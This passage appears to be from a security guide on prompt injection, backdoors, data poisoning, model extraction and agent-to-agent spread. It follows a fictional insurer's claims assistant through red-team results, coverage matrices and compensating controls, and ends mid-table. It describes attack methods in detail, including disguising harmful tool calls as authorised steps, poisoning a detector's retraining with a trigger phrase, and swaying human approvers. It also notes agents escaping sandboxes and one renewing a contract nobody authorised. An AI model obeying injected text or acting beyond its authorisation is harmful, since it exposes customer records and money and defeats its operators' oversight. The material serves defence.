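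Kurakin and colleagues read the attackers' records to see what made Argon better. Its agents checked the shared results more often and moved to promising strategies sooner. They were also better at making the unwanted action look like a step in the user's task and at rewording a message that had made the defender suspicious. The researchers think skill in prompt injection goes with skill in other kinds of hacking, since Argon also scored highest on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. That comparison includes only five attackers, and the other four attackers' rankings on the two tests do not match closely.

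### What the Argon figures leave out

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker harmless goals in this test, to measure whether a model obeys instructions in the wrong place separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might log an unwanted blood pressure reading but refuse to send out a customer's medical file, so the test could overstate the risk of real harm. They reply that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps to cause harm. For example, listing, encrypting and deleting files are all routine, but together they can amount to ransomware. This is plausible, but their test required only one unwanted tool call, so they did not measure how often an agent would complete such a sequence.

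The main results leave out Google's external defences. A customer who uses Argon with those defences switched on should be better protected than the 66% suggests, but the main results do not show by how much.

One smaller test kept the external defences on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, most of which had openly malicious goals, and succeeded in 6 of them (7.5%) within 25 queries. In the synthetic scenarios, the same attacker succeeded against the same defender about 89% of the time within 150 queries. The external defences, the malicious goals and the smaller query budget may all have contributed to the lower rate, but these results don't show how much each one contributed.

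The test design may also make Argon look stronger than it is. In the main test, the attackers used a fixed list of strategies that the researchers had prepared by attacking an older Gemini model. In another test, the attackers started with an empty list and could add each strategy that worked, then reuse it in later scenarios. When Argon attacked 3.8 Flash, Flash's resistance within 150 queries fell from 34% with the fixed list to 5% with the growing one. The researchers did not report the same test with Argon as the defender. A real attacker would remember what had worked before, so Argon's resistance to such an attacker could be well below 66%.

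Google DeepMind was also testing its own company's models, which gave it a commercial reason to make Argon look good. Its researchers had a professional reason to show that their new attack works. The comparison with open-weight models deserves the most caution, because another team might have chosen different scenarios, settings or competitors. The finding that attacks can succeed against Argon is more convincing, because it goes against Google's commercial interest.

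### Training against stronger attacks

Some recent defences have held up much better against adaptive attacks than those of 2025. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two weaknesses in Meta SecAlign. SecAlign's developers trained it only on simple static attacks, and their method kept its behaviour close to that of the undefended model, even on text where that model obeys injections. SecPO instead trains a model to respond as the undefended model would if the injection were not there. It also trains the model on much stronger attacks, each the best of up to 240 candidates.

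Chen and colleagues then ran the search by Nasr and colleagues on AgentDojo with 800 attempts per task. It succeeded in 8.8% of tasks against their version of Qwen3.6-27B and in 78.8% against Meta SecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3% against their model and 94.0% against Meta SecAlign. The stronger training attacks cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new training objective cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The model did about as well as before on nine benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

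This is a large improvement, and it suggests that Meta SecAlign failed more because its training attacks were weak than because training is a poor method of defence. But the developers tested their own defence, using a search from the same general family as the tool that generated their training attacks. Nasr and colleagues also measured a 96% attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, while Chen and colleagues measured 78.8%, so figures from the two papers should not be combined in one ranking. No one has yet tested the developers' model against an attacker as strong as a group of Argon agents.

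He and colleagues report similarly low rates for their own method, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's task. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded in less than 10% of cases, and the average success rates for two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. These rates are encouraging but imprecise. An attack that succeeds in 3 of 40 cases has an observed rate of 7.5%, but its true rate could be as high as 20%.

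### Is prompt injection nearly solved?

People who hold this view could cite Argon's results on recorded attacks, the failure of the weaker Gemini attackers and the low attack success rates for SecPO. The opposing view is that a low success rate mostly shows that the attacker was weak, and that each defence looks strong until a better attacker tests it, as happened to the 12 defences of 2025.

The results of Kurakin and colleagues allow a rough test of the second claim, because they include each Gemini model attacking itself. Within 150 queries, 3.6 Flash resisted its own attacks in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Argon in 87%. If attacker strength alone explained the results, resistance would not have risen so far while the attackers were also improving. Models also differed greatly in how well they resisted the same attacker. Argon's agents, with their full budget,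 failed in 66% of scenarios against Argon and in 1% against Kimi K3. Developers have evidently learned how to make models harder to attack, though some have been much more successful than others.

Deployers, however, do not replace their models every time a stronger attacker appears. The same version of Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of the time against an attacker of its own generation but 34% against Argon, a newer and stronger attacker. A test result can therefore go out of date even when the organisation has not changed its system.

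"Nearly solved" fairly describes known attacks on the best models, but not adaptive attacks by the strongest attackers, who still beat Argon in a third of scenarios, or attacks on many of the models that organisations can download and run today. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even low success rates can matter when an agent reads thousands of outside messages a day. Writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and then leaves behind.

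This affects how long the insurer's 30% figure remains useful. Beside the figure, the reviewer records the test date, the specialists' experience and the tools they had. He also asks the testers to keep the scenarios and run an automated search on them whenever a markedly stronger model goes on sale, even if the detector's version (2.3) and threshold (0.8) haven't changed.

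## Which attack techniques have no working mitigation?

After the tests, the insurer's reviewer finds several attack techniques that no deployed control has been shown to stop. The reasons for this differ, and each calls for a different response.

| Why the technique is unmitigated | Example at the insurer | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows a mitigation | A backdoor in the rented model, with a trigger the insurer cannot guess | Limiting what the model can do |
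| The insurer has not deployed a known mitigation | The detector does not read attachments | Extending the detector, then testing it |
| A deployed mitigation failed its test | Specialists beat the detector in 18 of 40 web-page scenarios | Replacing the detector or adding another control |
| The catalogue does not include the technique | A fraudster registers as a garage to get an email address into a claim file | Adding the technique to the reviewer's list |

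If nobody has attacked a control, the reviewer records its effectiveness as unknown. The technique it is meant to stop counts as unmitigated until somebody tests the control.

### Building a coverage matrix

A coverage matrix is a table with attack techniques as rows and controls as columns. Each cell records any evidence that the control works against that technique. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes two catalogues that list techniques that can be used as the rows. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on systems that use AI.

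In July 2026, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contained 101 techniques and 37 mitigations. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 26 mitigations for September 2025, so a matrix built then would now lack dozens of techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. Articles about ATLAS therefore go out of date quickly, and a reviewer should take the counts from the catalogue itself and note the release.

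The reviewer first chooses the techniques that apply. MITRE labels them by the kind of system they affect, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI. The insurer's detector is a classifier, so the reviewer can't leave out every technique that applies only to predictive AI and must include evasion. The reviewer can leave out the poisoning of an agent's memory, because the assistant keeps no memory between tasks. The reviewer writes down the reason for each omission, since the insurer might give the assistant a memory next year.

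MITRE also grades the evidence that attackers can use a technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. These grades can help a reviewer decide which rows to test first, but a technique graded "feasible" may become common soon after somebody publishes a tool for it.

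Each row then needs entries for what prevents the attack, what detects it, and what contains the harm. The reviewer can start with the possible mitigations that MITRE links to each technique. For prompt injection, these include filters, instructions to the model, safety training, checks on inputs and outputs, logging, and adversarial testing. Logging may detect an attack but will not prevent it, and testing only finds weaknesses, which somebody still has to fix.

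Some of the most useful controls are missing from that list because MITRE links them to later steps in the attack. User confirmation, for example, is listed under misuse of an agent's tools and data theft through those tools. To fill in the containment entry, the reviewer has to follow the attack from the injected text to the action it causes.

A link between a control and an attack technique doesn't show that the control works. MITRE says that filters "can prevent harmful inputs that can lead to prompt injection", but the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed in most scenarios.

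A missing link also doesn't prove that nothing works against a technique. At most 33 of the 101 techniques have no linked mitigation, and one of these is the theft of credentials from an agent's configuration. The insurer already takes a sensible precaution against this by keeping the mail password where the model cannot access it. Attackers carry out several of the others before the attack begins, on their own equipment, where the victim has no controls.

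### When prevention is not practical

ATT&CK is more explicit about such gaps. When preventive controls cannot easily stop a technique, MITRE says so on the technique's page and explains why. Often the reason is that the attacker is using ordinary features of the system. For example, an intruder may use a standard command to list the other computers on a network. Blocking the command would also hinder administrators, so it is better for defenders to watch for unusual use of it.

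The same approach works for AI systems only if the defender can see the attack. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, where it is difficult to mitigate. For example, an attacker who practiced on a purchased copy of the detector would leave no trace in the insurer's log.

### Votes and incidents

A reviewer who cannot test every row might start with the most serious risks according to other organisations. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published the third version of its top ten for language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the order:

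1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the system needs)
4. Supply-chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the search systems that find documents for a model
10. Improper output handling

OWASP compared practitioners' views with recorded incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Practitioners' views and the incident records agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure. Misinformation ranked only seventh, although it was among the leading risks by incidents.

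OWASP attributes the low number of clear injection cases in public databases to security teams' hard work to stop them. That may be true of organisations with good security teams, but others run models, such as Kimi K3, that offer little resistance to injection, so strong defences are unlikely to be the whole reason.

Another possible reason is that prompt injection is under-recorded. An attack can use prompt injection to cause disclosure, and the victim may notice only the disclosure. If an email containing injected instructions made the claims assistant send out a customer's record, the insurer might report a data leak without ever finding the email. An incident database would then count the leak under disclosure.

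Practitioners may also overrate prompt injection because they see so many demonstrations of it. In four ATLAS case studies, researchers used it in exercises against Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google Bard, Slack AI and an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. In two of the real incidents in the catalogue, attackers instead used stolen cloud credentials or hid malware in model files. These are only a few cases, but they fit the idea that criminals have often had easier methods.

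A low incident count may mean that few attackers have tried or that incidents went unrecorded, and the public evidence does not show which. Incident counts therefore cannot replace testing the control. The insurer keeps prompt injection at the top of its list because anybody who can send an email can try it and a successful attack could expose customer records.

### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

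Security engineers have largely solved SQL injection, an older problem that looks similar. The attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a website's search box, and the database runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database treats the text as data whatever it contains.

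In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C argues that prompt injection has no fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing inside it strictly separates instructions from data. Developers try to add that separation by training the model, marking the data and detecting attacks. David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as they have SQL injection.

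David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing them. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends that designers reduce the likelihood and harm of an attack instead of waiting for a complete fix. He suggests that a language model may be unsuitable if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

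One objection is that models have become much better at telling instructions from data, so recorded attacks now rarely work on the newest ones. Training can evidently make attacks rarer, but David C argues that it does not guarantee they will fail. Vassilev and colleagues similarly write in NIST's taxonomy that, because current mitigations do not protect fully, designers may assume injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input.

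The argument is about the model, but ordinary code around it can still block an action, whatever the model outputs. David C favours such safeguards and cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the claims assistant could tell a garage about its own repair after reading the garage's email, but it could not open another customer's record. The insurer would lose some useful functions, such as comparing the garage's estimate with those in other claims.

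The best available mitigation is therefore to use a model that resists most injections and to enforce limits on its actions outside the model. An attacker can still do harm within those limits. For instance, an injected email could make the assistant give the garage a wrong answer about its own repair.

### Backdoors and poisoned training data

A backdoored model behaves normally except when it encounters a trigger chosen by the attacker, which causes harmful behaviour. The attacker may plant the backdoor by altering the model directly or by poisoning its training data. MITRE recommends testing a model to check that it does not respond to possible triggers, but testers do not know the trigger. If it consists of five words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and a tester trying a million every second would need about ten billion years to try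 them all.

Testers with access to the model's weights may be able to look for signs of a backdoor without guessing the trigger, but the insurer only rents its model, so its testers lack that access. Removing an unknown backdoor is also unreliable, because planted behaviour can survive safety training.

If a provider signs a model file, a customer can check that nobody has changed the file since, but not whether the model was clean when the provider signed it.

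Scanning model files for malicious code is a separate and easier problem, but scanners can still fail. In an ATLAS case study, researchers at the security firm ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The site's scanner worked only if it could read a whole file, and the attackers had apparently damaged their files on purpose. The scanner did not flag them, but the malicious code still ran because the loading program reached it before the damaged part. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner to catch this attack. Until that change, the deployed mitigation had failed. Customers who had not scanned their downloads had also left a known mitigation unused.

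MITRE's suggestions for countering data poisoning include recording where the data came from, controlling who can change it, removing suspicious examples and testing the finished model. These measures make tampering harder, but a record of where the data came from does not show whether the supplier was honest.

The insurer finds that its detector could be exposed in this way, because the maker retrains it partly on messages that customers' staff have released as harmless. An attacker could send many innocent emails containing an unusual phrase and wait for staff to release them. The retrained detector might learn to treat the phrase as a sign of safe mail, and the attacker could then include that phrase in a real injection. The maker's records would correctly show that every message came from a customer.

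The insurer can rerun its file of known attacks after each update. This would reveal a general decline in the detector but would probably miss a weakness that appears only when the input contains the attacker's phrase. Keeping the previous version would let the insurer revert to it if somebody discovered the poisoning.

Because the insurer rents its model, its best mitigation for a backdoor is to choose the provider carefully and limit what any model can do. A second model may not help much if it comes from the same source, so the insurer should find out whether the tool-call checker runs on the same rented model as the assistant. If it does, one backdoor could affect both.

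### Copying a model through ordinary queries

An attacker can extract a model by training a copy on its answers to many queries. The copy may be valuable in itself, or the attacker may use it to practise further attacks. Each query can look like normal use, so the owner has no single malicious message to block.

MITRE suggests limiting the number of queries, giving less precise answers, logging use and testing how easily somebody could extract the model. Query limits slow an attacker, but they depend on recognising who is asking. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, someone with 50 accounts could still collect a million answers in 20 days. Less precise answers help most when a model returns numbers, such as the detector's scores. If the model's product is text, making it worse also harms honest users.

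Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detection of suspicious queries. They add that differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits what a model reveals about individual training examples, does not guarantee protection against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. The best mitigation therefore combines account checks, limits and monitoring, which makes copying the model slower and more expensive.

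Extraction of the assistant's model is mainly a problem for its provider. The insurer has more reason to worry about extraction of the detector, but query limits on its own system would not affect an attacker who had bought a copy. The insurer can reasonably accept this risk if it also assumes that a serious attacker has practised evading the detector.

### Spread from one agent to another

An attacker can use injected text to instruct an agent to copy that text into whatever it writes next. If another agent reads the copy and obeys it, the attack spreads without further work by the attacker. MITRE lists only three mitigations for this self-replication: filters, instructions to the model and safety training. An attacker may be able to get past all three with the right wording.

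The risk of wide spread depends on the average number of further agents that each compromised agent takes over:

R = number of agents it writes to × chance that the message takes over each one

Suppose each agent writes to 40 others and the message works on 5% of them. R is then 2, so the number of newly compromised agents doubles at each step until the attack runs out of new targets. If each agent could write to only 10 others, R would be 0.5 and the attack would die out after reaching an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) = 2 agents, including the first.

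The 5% chance of success may be far too low if it comes from an ordinary test. A message that has already taken over one agent is more likely to work on the next, which may run on the same model with the same instructions. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks can also transfer between different models. With a 50% chance of success, R would be 1.5 even if each agent wrote to only three others.

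Restricting which agents can write to each other, and what they can send, is therefore likely to be more dependable than asking each agent to recognise a bad message. OWASP's *Input threats* has a separate entry for attackers who forge or alter the structured messages that agents exchange. Digital signatures would help against forgery by letting agents check who sent a message, but would not stop a compromised agent from signing a malicious message of its own. Malicious messages can still spread wherever agents have to exchange free text.

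The insurer has only one assistant, but some of the garages it writes to may use agents to read their mail. An attacker could use the assistant to send those agents a message from an address that the garages trust.

### The claims assistant's matrix

When a technique has no working mitigation, the insurer can remove the exposure, detect the attack, contain the harm or accept the risk. Removing the exposure is the most certain option, but it usually means giving up a function, such as the assistant's ability to open web pages. Detection is worthwhile when somebody can act before the damage is permanent, as with a payment that the bank can recall, but it is too late once a stranger has read a customer record. If the insurer accepts a risk, it should name the person who made the decision and set a date to reconsider it.

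The reviewer fills in six rows for the techniques that matter most. "Unknown" means that nobody has tested the control against an adaptive attacker.

| Technique | Prevention | Detection | Containment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in an email or web page | Detector failed in 24 of 80 scenarios; other model-based controls unknown | Log records it; unknown whether staff would notice | Payments: hold works, handlers' judgement unknown. Emails and web requests: none | Contain |
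| Injection in an attachment or customer record | No detector; other model-based controls unknown | As above | As above | Extend the detector and contain |
| Backdoor in the rented model | Provider's checks unknown | As above | As above | Contain |
| Poisoned training data for the detector | Maker's checks unknown | Known attacks, rerun after updates, would show a general decline only | Other controls unknown | Detect, and keep the previous version |
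| Copying the detector's behaviour | None | None | Other controls unknown | Accept |
| Spread to another company's agent | Model-based controls unknown | Log records it; unknown whether staff would notice | None | Contain |

Many entries in the matrix are unknown because the specialists have so far tested only the detector. For the injection rows, the insurer should pay for adaptive tests of the hardened model and the tool-call checker. Such tests would reveal little about a backdoor, since the testers would still not know the trigger.

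In four of the six rows, no code limits where the assistant can send an email. Three of those four also involve unrestricted web requests. The insurer would therefore gain more from limiting these two actions than from buying a second detector, which would address only the injection rows and might fail on the same messages as the first.

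## Which controls can compensate for a weak one?

The insurer's input detector failed in 24 of 80 scenarios, so the insurer needs compensating controls, which limit the harm once an attack gets past the detector.

### What counts as a compensating control

The term "compensating control" comes from standards that deal with missing controls more than weak ones. NIST's glossary defines compensating controls as those an organisation uses in place of baseline controls to provide "equivalent or comparable protection". According to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, organisations often choose one because the baseline control is technically infeasible, is not cost-effective or gets in the way of their work. For example, a small organisation with too few staff to divide a sensitive job between two people might audit that job more often instead. The organisation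 must explain why it could not use the baseline control and how the substitute meets the requirement, and it must assess and accept the risk of relying on the substitute.

Companies that handle payment cards follow stricter rules. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) allows a company to use a compensating control only if the company has a legitimate and documented constraint, and an assessor re-examines the control at each annual assessment. The control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, give a similar level of defence, and go "above and beyond" the company's other obligations under the standard. It must also address any extra risk from not meeting the requirement as written.

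The insurer's detector is present but weak, and the same criteria are still useful. A reviewer can turn them into three questions and add a fourth that matters for AI systems:

- Does the control serve the same purpose as the weak one?
- Does it give comparable protection?
- Does it add to what the organisation already had to do?
- Could it fail for the same reason?

The insurer's detector looks for malicious text to stop outsiders from using the assistant to steal records or money. A rule about who may receive email serves the same purpose without examining any text. The PCI Security Standards Council gives an example of a substitute that does not serve the original purpose. A company that sends administrators' passwords over the network unencrypted cannot compensate by requiring complex passwords, because an eavesdropper can read a complex password as easily as a simple one.

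Reviewers have to judge separately for each harm whether a compensating control gives comparable protection. A rule about recipients might protect customer records better than the detector does, but it would not stop an injected email from making the assistant give a garage a wrong answer. An organisation may therefore need several compensating controls for one weak control. When a company cannot yet fix a software flaw because the vendor has not released an update, the PCI Security Standards Council suggests separating the network into segments, limiting which devices can reach the flawed part, and monitoring all traffic to it.

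Asking about existing duties stops an organisation from counting the same control twice. The insurer already has to log the assistant's actions, so the log cannot compensate for the weak detector. An existing control may count if the organisation introduced it for a different reason. For example, if the insurer began holding payments for approval to prevent fraud by its own staff, it can count the hold as a compensating control against injection.

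Neither standard separately requires that a compensating control not fail for the same reason as the weak one. The insurer needs this requirement because most of its controls rely on a model's judgement, and a message that fools one model might fool another. Even human approval can fail along with the assistant if the claims handler sees only a summary that the assistant wrote, because an attacker who has hijacked the assistant controls what the handler reads.

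### Starting from the harm

To find out which compensating controls a system needs, the reviewer assumes that an attacker has hijacked the model and asks which actions are still possible. Security teams call this assuming breach. In an article for SC Media, the security firm Sophos compares it to a change about ten years ago, when teams stopped trying to keep all malware from running and focused on limiting the damage. The article cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

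OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines three terms. An agent's *reachable surface* is everything it could read, do or contact. Its *effective blast radius* is the damage the agent could still cause with the controls working. Its *maximum completed effect* is the worst result the agent could cause before a person or a separate control has to decide whether it may continue.

At the insurer, a hijacked assistant could open one customer record after another and email each to a stranger. The model-based controls might stop it, but the reviewer assumes they fail. The worst the assistant could do is therefore leak every record it can read. With payments, the worst it could do is add a false one to the approval queue, because a handler still has to release the money.

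The reviewer also has to consider together all the routes by which data can leave. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each message before it is sent. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and the data might leave by another permitted route. The claims assistant can put data into the address of a web page it opens, so the insurer would gain little from restricting email alone.

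This approach also makes rule-based controls easier to test, because testers do not need a successful injection. They can replace the model with a short program that proposes each harmful action on the reviewer's list, then check whether the other controls block those actions.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them stops the attack. According to Willison, researchers often report such attacks on commercial products, and vendors have promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the agent's external communication.

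That route can be hard to recognise. Any web request a tool makes could carry stolen data, even if it only loads an image, and so could a link that the user clicks. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is not good enough in web security.

The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker who wants a false payment may not need any private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

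- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Preparing a payment changes state, so it falls under C. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision by a person who approves actions or by another reliable check.

Meta describes three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The developer could restrict property A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without sensitive data. The developer could also restrict C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The claims assistant has to read mail from strangers and needs customer data to answer it, so C is the easiest property for the insurer to restrict.

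An agent may also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because an instruction from a web page could still be in the agent's context when it reads the private data.

Limiting a property protects less than removing it. An assistant that may write only to trusted recipients can still communicate externally, so its security depends on which recipients are trusted. Meta also warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its replies, and that it can fail if users approve warnings without reading them.

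### Limiting what an agent can read and do

A system prompt that tells a model to show users only data they are allowed to see is easy to override. In the guidance that Help Net Security summarises, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend enforcing the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data. The organisation's existing access system applies those permissions to each query and filters the results before they reach the model. The agent therefore cannot open a record that its user could not open in the ordinary application.

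Matching an AI assistant's access to its user's helps only to the extent that the user's permissions are narrow. Every claims handler at the insurer can open any customer's record, so giving the assistant the handler's access would not reduce the damage it could do. The insurer has to limit each task to the records of the claim the handler is working on.

A default-deny check limits actions in a similar way. Ordinary code examines every tool call and refuses it unless a rule permits it. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this the most critical design pattern for securing agents, because it keeps working when an attacker controls the model. They name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as programs organisations can use to apply such rules at scale.

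The insurer's tool-call checker also examines every action, but a language model decides whether to block it. OpenAI separates enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends referring a decision to a person. It advises against relying on advisory checks alone to prevent anything that must not happen automatically. The insurer's checker can block an action, but it is no more reliable than the model's judgement.

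The weakness of default-deny is that somebody has to write the rules, and an attacker can use anything the rules permit. In an OpenAI example that involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, yet nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. A stricter rule could block the renewal, but stricter rules may also block legitimate work that their writers didn't foresee.

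### Limiting where data can go

An allowlist specifies the permitted destinations, and code blocks all others. For email, the code compares the recipient's address with the list before sending. No wording can change the result of this check, so the attacker has to get an address onto the list or use one already there.

How addresses get onto the list therefore matters as much as the check. If the code accepted any address in a customer record, an attacker could type one into the web form where customers describe their accident. The code should take addresses only from contact fields that staff have verified, and the assistant should have no permission to change those fields. A fraudster who registers as a garage would still get an address onto one claim.

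Web access also needs a list of permitted sites, but that may not be enough. An attacker might have an account on a permitted file-sharing site, for example. A web address written by the model can also contain stolen data. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant open only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it constructed itself.

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network connections a process can use. It is most useful for agents that run code. According to the Sophos article in SC Media, most agent products offer some kind of sandbox, but it is often switched off, and agents have escaped from sandboxes. A sandbox also doesn't prevent misuse of the tools an agent needs for its job. The claims assistant cannot run code, and a thief would use its ordinary email tool, so a sandbox would add little protection.

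Keeping secrets from the agent is another partial protection. A separate program stores the password or access key and adds it to a request after the agent has chosen the action. A hijacked agent has no key to reveal, which would have prevented the chat leaks that NVIDIA's testers found. But if the agent writes the whole request, an attacker could have the request sent to his own server, and the program might attach the key. Sophos recommends sealed tools, where the agent chooses an operation and fills in some values while separate code fixes the destination and format. Sophos found no project that fully provides this.

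At the insurer, an attacker would not need the mail password, because a hijacked assistant could use the mail program to send a record for him.

### Human approval

A person reviewing an action can notice that it makes no sense even if no rule forbids it. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend sending every high-impact action to a person for approval, even when the system rates it as safe with high confidence. Human approval is also the usual safeguard when an agent needs all three of Meta's properties.

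People who approve many harmless actions may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Suppose ten handlers at the insurer each approve 100 payments a week, and attackers get two false payments a year into the queue. The average handler would see one false payment every five years, among about 26,000 genuine ones.

An attacker can also write text meant to persuade the person who approves an agent's actions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that asking users to endorse actions brings back a human judgement that an attacker can target. They do not measure how often such an attack would work or how quickly approval fatigue sets in.

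A more detailed display can help the reviewer. OpenAI advises organisations to show the proposed effect, the resource it would change and its destination, as well as the tool's name. Ordinary code should fill in these details from the payment system, because a hijacked assistant might describe a stranger's account as the garage's usual one. The insurer can measure how attentive its handlers are by occasionally adding a fake payment to the queue, with a block that stops any money from leaving.

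Approval also slows the work, and some vendors are requiring less of it. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for three of its subscription plans in 2026. In this mode, the agent doesn't ask the user to approve each step. An organisation that relies on human approval should check after every update that the product still requires it.

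### Detection and fast revocation

Detection can compensate for weak prevention if a person or a program stops the attack before the harm is complete. Agents act in milliseconds, so Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. They want containment to cover the agent's credentials and sessions, outgoing traffic, tools, and access to data at the same time.

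The OpenAI guide explains that stopping a task may leave another service holding a valid access token, and that work already under way can continue after the token is cancelled. Responders therefore need to stop the task and cancel the token, then check that the related work has stopped. Short-lived credentials reduce the damage if responders miss a token.

Thresholds are hard to set because agents do not behave like human users. Rittenhouse and Johnson suggest collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning the rules. Even then, a patient attacker can stay below the limit. If the insurer suspended the assistant after it opened 50 records in an hour, a fast thief would get at most 50, but one who took 40 an hour would not trigger the suspension. Revoking the assistant's access also does not protect records that a stranger has already read.

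### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, goes further than adding checks around an ordinary agent. It changes how the agent works so that untrusted text cannot choose the agent's actions. Suppose a handler asks the claims assistant to answer a garage's question about a repair. A version built on CaMeL would work as follows:

1. **Plan from the trusted request.** One model reads the handler's request, but not the garage's email, and writes a short program: find the email, extract the question, look up the repair, draft an answer and send it to the garage.
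2. **Handle untrusted data separately.** A second model reads the email and returns the question. This model has no tools, so an injected instruction to send another customer's record has nothing to act through.
3. **Track where data came from.** Ordinary code runs the program and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. The draft answer inherits the labels of the email and the claim data used to write it.
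4. **Check the policy before each action.** Before sending the answer, the code compares its labels with a rule, such as one that lets data from a claim go only to the people involved in it. If the rule does not permit the action, the code refuses it or asks the handler.

An injected email could still make the second model return a false question, which could lead to a wrong answer, but it could not add a step to the plan. This guarantee is stronger than the one training gives, because it holds even if the second model follows every injected instruction.

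According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. The threat model, as CaMeL's developers define it, excludes attacks that only produce misleading text.

They also found that information could leak indirectly. For example, a plan might open a certain web page only if the customer has made a previous claim. The request contains no customer data, but the page's owner can learn about the earlier claim from the visit. An attacker may also be able to cause an error whose occurrence reveals something private. Tracking explicit copies of data does not catch these leaks.

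The loss of usefulness could be larger for tasks that depend on what an outsider writes. If a handler asks the assistant to do whatever a garage's email requests, the plan cannot be completed until something has read the email. CaMeL asks the user for approval in such cases, which brings back the problem of fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues call these tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence.

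Few organisations could adopt CaMeL quickly, because it requires developers to rewrite the agent. The Sophos article, written after April 2026, reports that no production-grade version existed and that no mainstream agent product, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted the design. The insurer would have to build and maintain its own version.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks the name and inputs of each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules for each task and may widen them as tool results come back. Code enforces the rules, but an attacker who could influence the model might get it to permit a harmful action.

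In June, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether this would happen. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, which also wrote Progent's rules. They used three AgentDojo applications (banking, Slack and an office workspace), with eight user tasks from each and all the attacker's goals. Their adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a harmless, already authorised step so that the rule-writing model would allow it. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs, and the share of tasks completed under the standard attack.

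| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
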